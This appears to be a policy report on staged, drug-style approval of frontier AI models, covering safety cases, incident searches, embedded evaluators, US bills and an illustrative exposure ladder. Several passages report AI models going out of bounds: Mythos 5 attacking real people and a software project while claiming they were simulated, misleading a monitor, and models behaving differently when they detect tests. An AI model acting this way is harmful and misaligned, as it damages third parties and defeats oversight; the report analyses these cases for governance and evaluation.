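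Evaluators had switched off the safeguards in all these tests to see what the models could do. Measuring capability requires this, but it makes testing more dangerous than ordinary use. Unlike a volunteer in a Phase 1 drug trial, the maintainer had not agreed to take part, and an approval check just before public release would have come too late to protect them. Testing therefore needs its own limits on exposure. Anthropic now requires outside partners to meet security conditions before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

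Incident records are only as complete as the search behind them. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While preparing material for METR, it discovered that it had missed some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automatic scan flagged, and the search found nothing else as serious. This is fairly strong evidence that no similar incident had gone unnoticed, though the reviewer was one of Anthropic's own models.

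The four incidents involved seven of 481 million runs, but few of the other runs can have combined a hacking exercise with an open internet connection. In AISI's tests, which did combine them, Mythos 5 went out of bounds 21% of the time. Neither figure predicts how often the model would do this for an ordinary customer.

### Putting the evidence into one argument

A safety case combines these kinds of evidence so that a test can cover a weakness in monitoring, or vice versa. Suppose a pre-release test misses 20% of dangerous models and a monitor misses 10%. If their failures are independent, only 2% will get past both. But if the same feature of a model causes both to fail, as many as 10% could. In the Mythos 5 incident, the reasoning that justified the attack also misled one of the monitors, so a safety case can't rely on simply multiplying the miss rates.

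Anthropic's Risk Reports resemble safety cases, and METR has reviewed several. The February 2026 report argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* said that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, but it didn't say the model was dangerous. A gate that requires a sound argument can stop a safe model, just as a drug regulator can reject a good drug after a badly designed trial.

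METR was more satisfied with the August edition. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but added that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If experts with access to private data can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, the threshold is too vague to use in deciding whether a release goes ahead.

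### Why drug-style approval fits poorly

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine whether a regulator could judge such evidence the way the FDA judges drug trials. They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must run tests before taking a further step, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. Because the regulator can refuse, companies test more than they otherwise would. Companies also want a good reputation with the regulator because they will need its approval for their next product. Carpenter and Ezell argue that this works for drugs under conditions that frontier AI often doesn't meet.

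One difficulty is defining the product. A drug regulator can pool results from thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule, but it is unclear how much a developer or customer can change an AI model before it counts as a new product.

The harms are also deeply uncertain. Drug regulators know that many drugs damage the liver, and they know how to measure the damage and roughly how much it harms patients. For many AI risks, nobody can estimate a probability, and there may be harms that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI safety tests to the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Anthropic's experience supports the comparison. Before the 2026 incidents, it had never run a test in which a hacking exercise mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted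 scope.

Harm from AI can also spread, and it can begin before anyone sells the product. An unsold drug that failed its trials is unlikely to hurt anyone, but a thief could copy an unreleased model and use it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether regulators should approve some large training runs as well as releases.

Many organisations may take part in developing an AI system. A company that builds a service on someone else's model can change the model's risks without knowing enough about it to test it properly. Falling costs could let small laboratories build powerful models too, and developers could move to countries with weaker rules. Supervision would take many people. US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and nothing comparable exists for AI. Even under FDA oversight, drug companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to run further studies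 five years after the agency's 2008 approvals.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data centre operators may be able to detect it, and high costs may keep the number of developers small. They also note that drug approval developed over decades. A 1906 US law let the government remove bad drugs from the market, but it gained the power to stop them beforehand only in the 1930s, after advances in pharmacology. AI regulators could likewise start with registration, reporting and incident records, and learn from these which risks they can measure. Carpenter and Ezell also raise the main objection to this plan, that the worst disasters might happen before regulators have learned enough.

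*Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable to approval regulation and urges governments to consider it seriously. But it also lists preparations they should make before applying it to frontier models, so the disagreement is largely about how soon approval could work. Since 2024, the US government has found the leading developers easily enough to intervene in two releases in one month, but it is still hard to know what to test for.

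### Behaving differently in a test

A test is also less informative if the model detects it. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass every gate and then cause harm in use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), AISI researchers found no confirmed sabotage by the four models they tested. This result is encouraging, but a model that had detected the test could also have produced it.

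The problem in the 2026 incidents was different. Mythos 5 did harm while describing the real world as a test. To investigate, AISI recreated its July exercise in simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, though Mythos 5 was the worst.

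Anthropic reached a similar view of its own incidents after first describing them as closer to operational failures. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When they made the setting look more real, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions did not meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer outputs without the rest of the transcript were much more likely to treat those outputs as signs of a real system.

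An evaluator therefore can't dismiss bad behaviour in a test just because the model wrote that nothing was real, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating it as important evidence. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. In Anthropic's recreation of a hacking exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. AISI also found that newer Claude models attacked less but more often said they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of testing explains the improvement. A simulation alone can't settle this, because models that say they are being tested would be correct.

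### New settings and new versions

A model's behaviour in one setting often fails to predict its behaviour in another. Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal that misbehaviour this severe was possible. Small differences in a task can also change a model's behaviour a great deal. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, but it did so much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An unreleased research model stopped its attack once it realised that the target was real, but it carried on in most reruns of the episode. A single good outcome is therefore weak evidence, and evaluators can learn much more by repeating a scenario with small changes.

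After an update, a model may perform better or worse than older evidence suggests. The fall from 80% to 30% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 was an improvement, but a change that large shows that a test of one version may reveal little about the next. OpenAI tested its models again for the August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, found that neither new model reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and kept its existing safeguards. Evaluators can repeat such tests far faster than a drug company can repeat a trial.

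Some arguments can also cover future versions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, and that the same was true of later models within a stated scope. Stating the scope makes clear when the old evidence no longer applies, but somebody still has to check whether each new model falls within it.

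### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers hold most of this evidence. Outside evaluators used to see little more than the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage couldn't have caught recent incidents that began much earlier in development. Such testing also reveals little about whether a company's monitors cover all its models or how staff respond to warnings. Apollo is one of several evaluators that now have people working inside a developer.

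| Evaluator and host | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and research | Six staff with employee-like access; Anthropic can redact reports but not veto them |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the company's monitors | METR sets priorities within the agreed access |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
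| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour | A six-week pilot on site |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but publishes some findings |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that METR's team has company equipment and a workspace at Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, with less access and narrower rights to publish.

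METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its first big report under this arrangement, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to the report, Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. This concern is legitimate because publishing such information could increase the risk METR was assessing. METR was also allowed to tell readers that its findings depended on hidden evidence. But readers still have to trust METR's judgement, whereas anyone could compare an i3 evaluator's report with a plan published in advance.

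OpenAI's terms are tighter in some respects. Under the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of its work essential.

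Altman promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the choice of evaluators. A six-week visit may be long enough to review a set of tests, but it can't show whether the company acts on warnings year after year.

Access doesn't make a reviewer independent. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and ties that would disqualify a financial auditor. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges is right that METR can't stop a release, but outside review has already produced evidence that Anthropic had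 missed. Preparing to share transcripts with METR led the company to find the fourth incident. METR also publicly criticised Anthropic's February report.

### Matching the evidence to the harm

A limited release gives better evidence about frequent, recoverable harms than any laboratory test, as long as its customers resemble those who will get the model next. If a model often gives harmful medical advice, the developer can find cases through monitoring or complaints, estimate the rate, correct the fault and check that the rate falls. Most of the people affected can recover if someone catches the mistake early.

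By the rule of three, a million uses without incident would provide almost no evidence about whether a model causes a catastrophe once in a billion uses, and if the catastrophe did happen, the evidence would have come too late.

The developer then needs other arguments for releasing the model. It can try to show that the model can't cause the harm even with good tools, a large budget and no safeguards. This argument weakens as models become too capable for the available tests to measure, as METR's 38 tasks show. If the model can cause the harm, the developer has to show that its safeguards withstand skilled people trying to break them, and that the model won't cause the harm on its own initiative. The developer could also argue that the model adds little to what attackers can already get, as Anthropic did after the Fable 5 bypass.

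Reviewers need to see the underlying evidence, including what the company redacts from public reports, because they can't reduce these arguments to an accident rate. They also have to judge each serious harm separately, because a good record in medical use is not evidence about the risks from weapons.

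## How could staged approval of frontier AI be designed?

Nobody in the United States yet has clear legal authority to review the evidence about a frontier model and decide how widely its developer may release it. Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, has said the Trump administration was considering allowing the release of advanced models only after they had been "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". Members of Congress, AI companies and researchers have drafted more detailed plans. Most would have the government make one decision about each model, but together they contain many of the parts a staged system would need.

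### What the proposals would do

*Certified Safe* (2024) borrows from how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new aircraft. A developer would need permission to start any training run above a computing threshold. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on a list of requirements and an experiment to check each one. A model that passed would receive a "deployment card" stating the conditions for its legal use.

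Anthropic's framework, published in June 2026 and summarised in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would require large developers to test their models, publish the results and pay for an independent review. It would also let the government block or deter dangerous releases. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework includes evaluations for severe risks, third-party audits and conditions for government purchases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that these requirements rely on methods that don't exist yet.

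The three main bills in Congress would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The table compares these bills with the other proposals, including a bill from Senator Mark Warner that would have given the government access to models 45 days before release.

| Proposal | What triggers review | Who tests | Can the government block a model? | Steps or one decision | How permission ends |
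|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* | A planned training run above a computing threshold | The developer, with the regulator checking | Yes, before training and before release | Two gates, then conditions on use | The developer has to keep meeting safety conditions |
| Anthropic's framework | A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, if its developer has over $500 million in AI revenue or spends over $1 billion on AI research | The developer and at least one independent evaluator | Yes, if it poses a significant risk of catastrophe | Release goes ahead unless the government blocks it | A blocking order, with rising fines for repeated violations |
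| OpenAI's blueprint | Severe risks from frontier models | The developer and outside auditors | It can refuse to buy the model | One gate, for government purchases | The government stops buying |
| FRONTIER Act | Each new frontier model | Licensed private verifiers, for the largest developers | Yes, if a catastrophic risk is imminent | Release goes ahead unless the government blocks it | An emergency order, which can cover internal use |
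| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | Independent verification organisations | Yes | One approval before release | The regulator can block a dangerous model |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Internal use, and then release | Government evaluators inside the company | Yes | A test before each | An emergency halt |
| Warner's bill | A release planned in 45 days | The government | The bill concerns access, not approval | One review period | There is no approval to withdraw |

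None of these plans, as their sponsors and reviewers describe them, would let a developer start with a thousand users and earn permission for a million. *Certified Safe* comes closest, because a regulator could write limits on use into the deployment card. The SAFE AI Act draft has another feature of staged approval, a government power to limit how fast a company's models become more capable, which a user cap can't do.

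Congress has passed none of the bills. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it, but Jay Obernolte, her Republican partner on the original, has not formally joined the new version. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Two Democrats and a Republican first outlined the SAFE AI Act in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and it is now a discussion draft.

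Warner asked the Senate on 29 September to pass his bill by unanimous consent, but Ted Cruz's objection alone blocked it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Cruz had also been negotiating a separate bill with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but those talks had stalled by the same day (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Any bill still pending when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

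The states' experience suggests that a full licensing system would be hard to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills on frontier AI failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. Meanwhile, the White House's SI Force, acting without Congress, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

### Who has to prove what

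The proposals differ most in what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. The MONITOR Act would bar a developer from releasing a model without approval, while the FRONTIER Act would allow the release unless the Commerce Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk. Inconclusive evidence is common. In August, for example, METR could say only that Anthropic's models had "plausibly" crossed the company's early warning threshold.

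Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill that would make it especially hard to block a model. Politico obtained the text, which Bot Mutiny summarises in *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

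The word "imminent" causes much of the difficulty. A model that could help someone make a virus over 18 months would be dangerous on the day of its release, even if nobody was planning an attack. The July incident in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project was a serious warning, but no harm resulted, so officials would have struggled to present it as an imminent billion-dollar risk. The FRONTIER Act takes such warnings more seriously, at least for reporting, because it counts theft of a model's weights and loss of control as critical incidents whether or not anyone is hurt (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

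A staged system can divide the burden of proof between the developer and the government. The developer would have to justify each expansion. The government would have to justify withdrawing access it had already allowed, unless an event on a list published beforehand had occurred. A regulator with doubts could then keep a model at its current stage without proving that disaster was near.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Senate talks included a dispute over who should do the testing. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that supports the FRONTIER Act, favours competing private verifiers because, he says, the technology moves too fast for fixed rules (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *What They’re Saying*). ARI replies that an independent private market doesn't exist yet, so the government should do the testing at first and gradually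 hand it over to approved firms.

ARI's order seems better for the dangerous early stages. Anthropic's draft bill lets developers pay evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This leaves the same conflict of interest as in i3, where grantees hired their own evaluators. The regulator could remove this conflict by collecting a fee from developers and assigning the evaluators itself.

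Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, though emergency powers would begin almost at once. A regulator could use part of those 18 months to learn what it can measure. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier Senate bill that would have had the Department of Energy start testing within 90 days. According to congress.wiki, the department would then have used the results to recommend standards and licensing rules. This approach would expand the regulator's powers in stages too, as it learned how to use them.

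### Why counting users isn't enough

A cap on the number of customers could restrict one use of a model while allowing another that probably creates more risk. Suppose a million people each ask a model questions for 10 minutes a day. They use it for about 167,000 hours a day in total, and a person reads nearly every answer before acting on it. A cap of 10,000 customers would exclude nearly all of them. The same cap would allow a thousand companies to each run 20 copies of the model around the clock, which adds up to 480,000 hours a day, most of them with nobody watching.

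A useful limit therefore has to cover at least three things besides the number of people:

- **Autonomy:** how long the model can work, and how many steps it can take, before a person checks it.
- **Tools:** whether it can only read, or can also send messages, spend money, run code and change other people's systems.
- **Copies:** how many can run at once, since a flaw in one is a flaw in all.

Each of these needs its own limit. If a regulator combined them into one score, a developer could offset a dangerous tool by having fewer customers, even though twenty customers would be too many for a model that could shut down a power grid.

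### An illustrative ladder

The following ladder, including its numbers, is only an illustration. No government or company has proposed it. An "unsupervised task" is one in which the model can affect outside systems without a person approving each step.

| Stage | Exposure limit | Evidence needed to enter | Time limits | What forces a step back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | 1,000 staff; no live internet; no unsupervised tasks | Capability tests during training; outside tests of containment and of security against theft | At least 4 weeks; expires after 6 months | The model reaches an outside system, or someone takes the weights |
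| Vetted users | 100 organisations; 100,000 unsupervised tasks a month, with approved tools only | Records of staff use; skilled attackers fail to get past the safeguards within a set budget | At least 4 weeks; expires after 6 months | One serious unauthorised action, or one bypass that gives attackers substantial new help |
| Capped public access | 1 million people; unsupervised tasks for verified customers only, limited by the record so far | Acceptable error rates among vetted users; monitors catch a stated share of planted misuse | At least 6 weeks; expires after a year | The same events, or a harm rate above the published limit |
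| General access | No cap on people; separate limits on unsupervised tasks and powerful tools | Stable harm rates; proof that reviewers and support staff can handle the larger volume | Expires after a year | A harm rate above the limit; a serious incident suspends the ability involved |
| Open weights | No limit is possible | Tests with safeguards removed, after retraining and with good tools; comparison with models people can already download | Permanent | Nothing can |

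The first stage of approval covers use inside the company, because a model can do damage before its release. In a letter to Senate leaders, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked for more examination of models before both internal and external use.

A regulator can let the number of users grow much faster than the amount of unsupervised work. Suppose vetted users run 100,000 unsupervised tasks in a month without a serious unauthorised action. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the rate of such incidents is about three per 100,000 tasks, so a regulator that will tolerate at most three expected incidents in the next month can allow only another 100,000 tasks. In the same month, the model could answer questions for a million people, because bad answers are usually easier to notice and correct than unauthorised actions.

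The regulator can raise later limits as the developer's record of clean tasks grows. If each month's allowance equals the total number of clean tasks so far, it doubles each month, from 100,000 in the second month to 1.6 million in the sixth. That growth would probably be too slow for a developer with a strong safety case and too fast for one whose vetted customers never attempted anything difficult. The regulator would also have to adjust for shared flaws.

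The expiry dates give developers a reason to keep producing evidence, but the regulator can miss deadlines too. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* finds that a bill giving the National Security Agency 21 days to test a model doesn't specify what happens if the tests take longer. In the ladder, a late decision on expansion would leave the model at its current stage. If the regulator was late in renewing a permission, existing customers could keep using the model, but the developer couldn't add new ones. This would protect customers who rely on the model while still giving both sides a reason to finish the review.

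### When the developer updates the model

Suppose a model in general access handles 10 million conversations a day, and its developer retrains it to write better code. The developer repeats the capability tests, and all the scores fall within a range the regulator approved beforehand. The update also needs no new tools, so it can skip the early stages. It still goes first to 5% of conversations for two weeks, while the old version handles the rest.

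Those two weeks produce 7 million conversations. If the old version makes a certain harmful error once in 10,000 conversations, the new one should make about 700 such errors at the same rate. A 20% increase would produce about 840, far too many to be chance, so the developer could withdraw the update before most customers received it. The same trial would be useless for a harm that occurs once in 100 million conversations, because the expected number of cases is 0.07. The developer would also need targeted tests for harms that rare.

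If an update to an approved model scored above the approved range on hacking, it would go back to internal use as a new model, and the old version would remain available. If the developer instead gave an unchanged model access to customers' bank accounts, only that feature would have to go back to internal use.

Developers could also avoid review by splitting a large change into small updates. If an update is exempt when it is no more than 3% more capable than the one before, ten updates can add 34% without a review. The regulator should therefore compare each update with the last version that passed every stage of approval.

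### When something goes wrong

Suppose a model in the capped public stage is testing the security of a customer's website. It mistakes a hospital with a similar name for the customer, breaks into the hospital's network and copies patient records. Claude Opus 4.7 made a similar mistake about a company's name in 2026.

The developer stops the task and suspends unsupervised security work for every public customer. It tells the hospital and the regulator, and preserves the logs. The model can still answer questions and write code under supervision, because nothing in the incident suggests those uses are unsafe. Vetted security teams can continue, but a person must now approve each action against an outside system. As with California's driverless cars, the suspension takes effect before any appeal.

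The developer and an independent evaluator then replay the episode many times with small changes. The customer may have typed the wrong address, in which case a check on ownership might be enough. If the model identified the hospital as a different organisation and attacked anyway, the problem is much more serious, and the regulator should move all unsupervised tasks back to the vetted stage.

To have the suspension lifted, the developer has to meet a requirement that the regulator published before the incident, such as 3,000 varied replays of the incident without another failure. That would put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 0.1% for replays of this kind. But the model might behave well because it detects that the replays are tests, so it would also have to complete another four weeks with vetted users. If nobody can find the cause, the suspension stays in place.

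Once a model is very widely used, a single incident shouldn't always reduce access to it. Suppose the published limit for a minor kind of breach is one in 10 million tasks, and customers run 20 million tasks a month. A model exactly at the limit would average two breaches a month, so a rule that suspended it after any breach would do so in most months. If the rule instead required six breaches in a month, that model would be suspended in fewer than 2% of months, while a model with four times the breach rate would be suspended in about 81%. A breach that could have killed people should still lead to a suspension the first time.

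### The stage with no way back

Releasing a model's weights openly doesn't fit staged approval well, because the developer can't withdraw them later. A reviewer also can't learn much from how the developer's own service behaves, since people who download the weights can remove the safeguards and retrain the model.

Before approving a model's publication, reviewers should give a skilled team the model without its safeguards, a realistic budget and permission to retrain it on dangerous material. They should then measure what the team can do that it couldn't do with models already available. This test can't anticipate the methods people will invent later, so the model should fall well short of the dangerous level. Publishing a model adds much less risk if an equally capable one is already open.

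Delaying the release of open weights also delays their benefits. Researchers can study open weights directly, hospitals can run them without sending patient data to another company, and small firms can build on them cheaply. Suppose these benefits are worth $10 billion a year more than those of hosted access, and another year of testing has a 60% chance of revealing a danger if there is one. Waiting a year would then cost $10 billion and avoid 60% of the expected harm, so it would be worthwhile if the expected harm exceeded about $17 billion, which is equivalent to a 2% chance of an $850 billion disaster.

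Sharing the weights with trusted institutions could serve as a middle stage, but only if the group is very small. If 200 institutions each have a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. With 20 institutions, the chance is 18%. Publishing smaller versions first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, is safer because each release exposes only a less capable model, though it provides less evidence about the largest one.

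A stolen model can skip from the first stage to the last, so a developer should have to show that its security is good before staff begin using the model, not shortly before public release. Anthropic's framework would require large developers to protect their whole development environment against outsiders and their own employees. Anthropic also asks for a way to report "distillation attacks", in which someone trains a copy on a hosted model's answers. Even hosted access isn't completely reversible, because such a copy remains after the developer withdraws access.

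### Would the delay do more harm than good?

Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the best-known objection. It points to deaths that critics attribute to slow approval of beta-blockers, and notes that drugs take 10 to 15 years to develop while AI models are often released and replaced in 10 to 15 months. A frontier model can also help with medicine, cybersecurity and scientific research at once, so a delay could slow progress across the economy. The paper also argues that officials would be too cautious, as critics say they are with drugs.

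Staged approval weakens this objection, because people who need a model most can have it early. But the saving may be modest. Suppose a new model would bring $100 million a week in benefits if everyone could use it. A regulator that spent 14 weeks making a single decision would cost the public $1.4 billion. The illustrative ladder also takes at least 14 weeks to reach general access, but if vetted users account for 10% of the benefits and the capped stage for 40%, the cost falls by a fifth, to about $1.1 billion.

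The ladder still costs $1.1 billion more than immediate release, so it has to prevent more than that in expected harm. If a model has a 1% chance of causing a $200 billion disaster, the expected harm is $2 billion, and the ladder would have to remove more than half of the risk. It could plausibly prevent that much harm from a model with new and dangerous abilities, but not from one only slightly better than models already on sale, which is a good reason to let small updates skip most of the ladder.

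The comparison with beta-blockers is also imperfect, because American heart patients had few alternatives in the early 1970s, whereas a customer waiting for a new model can usually keep using the last one. During the delay, that customer misses only the new model's improvements over the old one. The loss is greater when the new model can do something valuable that no other can, such as finding flaws in hospital software before criminals do. Those uses should have priority in the vetted stage.

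Out of Control supports voluntary testing, a rapid response to concrete threats and early access for cybersecurity defenders. It disagrees with staged approval about whether a developer should need permission to move to the next stage. Officials could still be too cautious under staged approval, because a regulator who would hesitate to ban a popular model might find it easy to keep it in the capped stage forever. The regulator should therefore have to give written reasons within a fixed time whenever it refuses an expansion.

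### Would the largest companies gain?

*Out of Control* also warns that approval favours companies that can afford lawyers and long delays. A $10 million safety review would take 2% of revenue at a company with $500 million in revenue, but 0.1% at one with $10 billion. Ball makes a related complaint in the findings of a draft federal statute, which describe a patchwork of state and local rules as a particular burden on startups and open-source communities.

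Staged approval helps small companies in two ways. They can enter the early stages with evidence that costs less to produce, much as untested school programmes could win small i3 grants. The user caps also matter less to them, since a limit of a million users would affect a company with 100 million customers but not a startup with 50,000.

Exempting small companies altogether, as Anthropic's thresholds do, would help them more. The FRONTIER Act similarly requires more of larger developers. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that only very large developers would need a licensed verifier to judge whether their safety practices were adequate. But a company's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A company with $400 million in AI revenue and $900 million in research spending would fall outside Anthropic's framework even if it trained the most capable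 model in the world. A better rule would exempt small companies by default but cover any company whose model passed a published capability threshold.

### Who would escape the rules?

Foreign rivals are a harder problem. The United States could apply the same limits to any hosted model sold to American customers, wherever its developer is based. It couldn't stop a developer abroad from publishing weights, or reliably stop Americans from downloading them. Because open models follow the leading closed ones so closely, staged approval in the United States can only delay the spread of new capabilities.

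That time still has some value if defenders use it to fix their systems, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview. But the value shrinks as the gap closes. Once an equivalent model is free to download, keeping an American one in the capped stage mostly hurts its customers, so the regulator should relax the limits. An agreement between governments could protect people for longer, but staged approval wouldn't produce one, and it leaves this objection mostly unanswered.

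Companies could also split their products to stay under the limits. A developer with a limit of a million users might sell the same model under five brands, or through resellers that each had their own limit. It might also divide a long unsupervised task into a hundred short ones. Staged approval makes this problem worse than a single approval would, because it sets more limits.

The regulator can prevent the simplest ways of evading a limit on use by counting all use of a model together, whoever sells it, and by treating linked tasks as one. Ball's draft defines a company's affiliates by direct or indirect control, which would cover subsidiaries but not independent resellers. Use of hosted models can be counted because every request reaches a server that somebody runs. Limits based on training operations are easier to evade, because a developer can train a small model to imitate a larger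 one, and the small model may stay below the threshold while keeping much of the larger one's ability. The regulator therefore needs capability tests as a second trigger.

### What if officials misuse the power?

A president could use approval to punish a company that criticised him or reward one that donated to his campaign. A five-stage system gives officials more opportunities to do this than a single decision does. Companies that expect to face the same officials every few months may also be reluctant to challenge them.

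The government already has some of this power but no clear rules for using it, as its interventions in June showed. The Institute for Law & AI wants Congress to replace such improvised measures with a proper law as soon as possible. Five Democratic senators complain about opaque standards in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). The choice is therefore partly whether officials keep using this power informally or a law defines it.

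A good law would make officials publish the requirement for each stage before anyone applies, decide by a deadline and give written reasons. The Senate negotiators' draft would let companies challenge a blocked release in federal court, but King & Spalding found that the bill with 21-day testing had no process for resolving disagreements over test results. An emergency order should also expire after a few weeks unless the government defends it before a judge. Staged approval makes such orders less necessary, since officials can reduce one kind of access instead of removing the model.

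Anthropic's draft bill protects developers from vindictive officials by letting the government act only against imminent disasters. But that limit would also prevent a fair regulator from holding a model at its current stage when the evidence is weak. Courts and published standards are a better protection because they make it harder to refuse approval for bad reasons while still allowing refusals for good ones.

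Out of Control also raises a constitutional objection. AI models produce text, and US courts are very suspicious of any rule that requires permission before someone speaks. The objection seems strongest against limits on publishing weights or answering questions, and much weaker against limits on a model's actions on other people's computers. Congress could reduce the legal risk by applying the strictest limits to unsupervised action, but the release of open weights, the least reversible stage, would then be the hardest to regulate.

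Even under a careful law, the regulator would keep its exact tests secret, because developers could train models to pass published tests, and questions about weapons might teach readers something dangerous. The regulator could still publish what each test measures and the score a model needs, and a judge with security clearance could check the rest in private.
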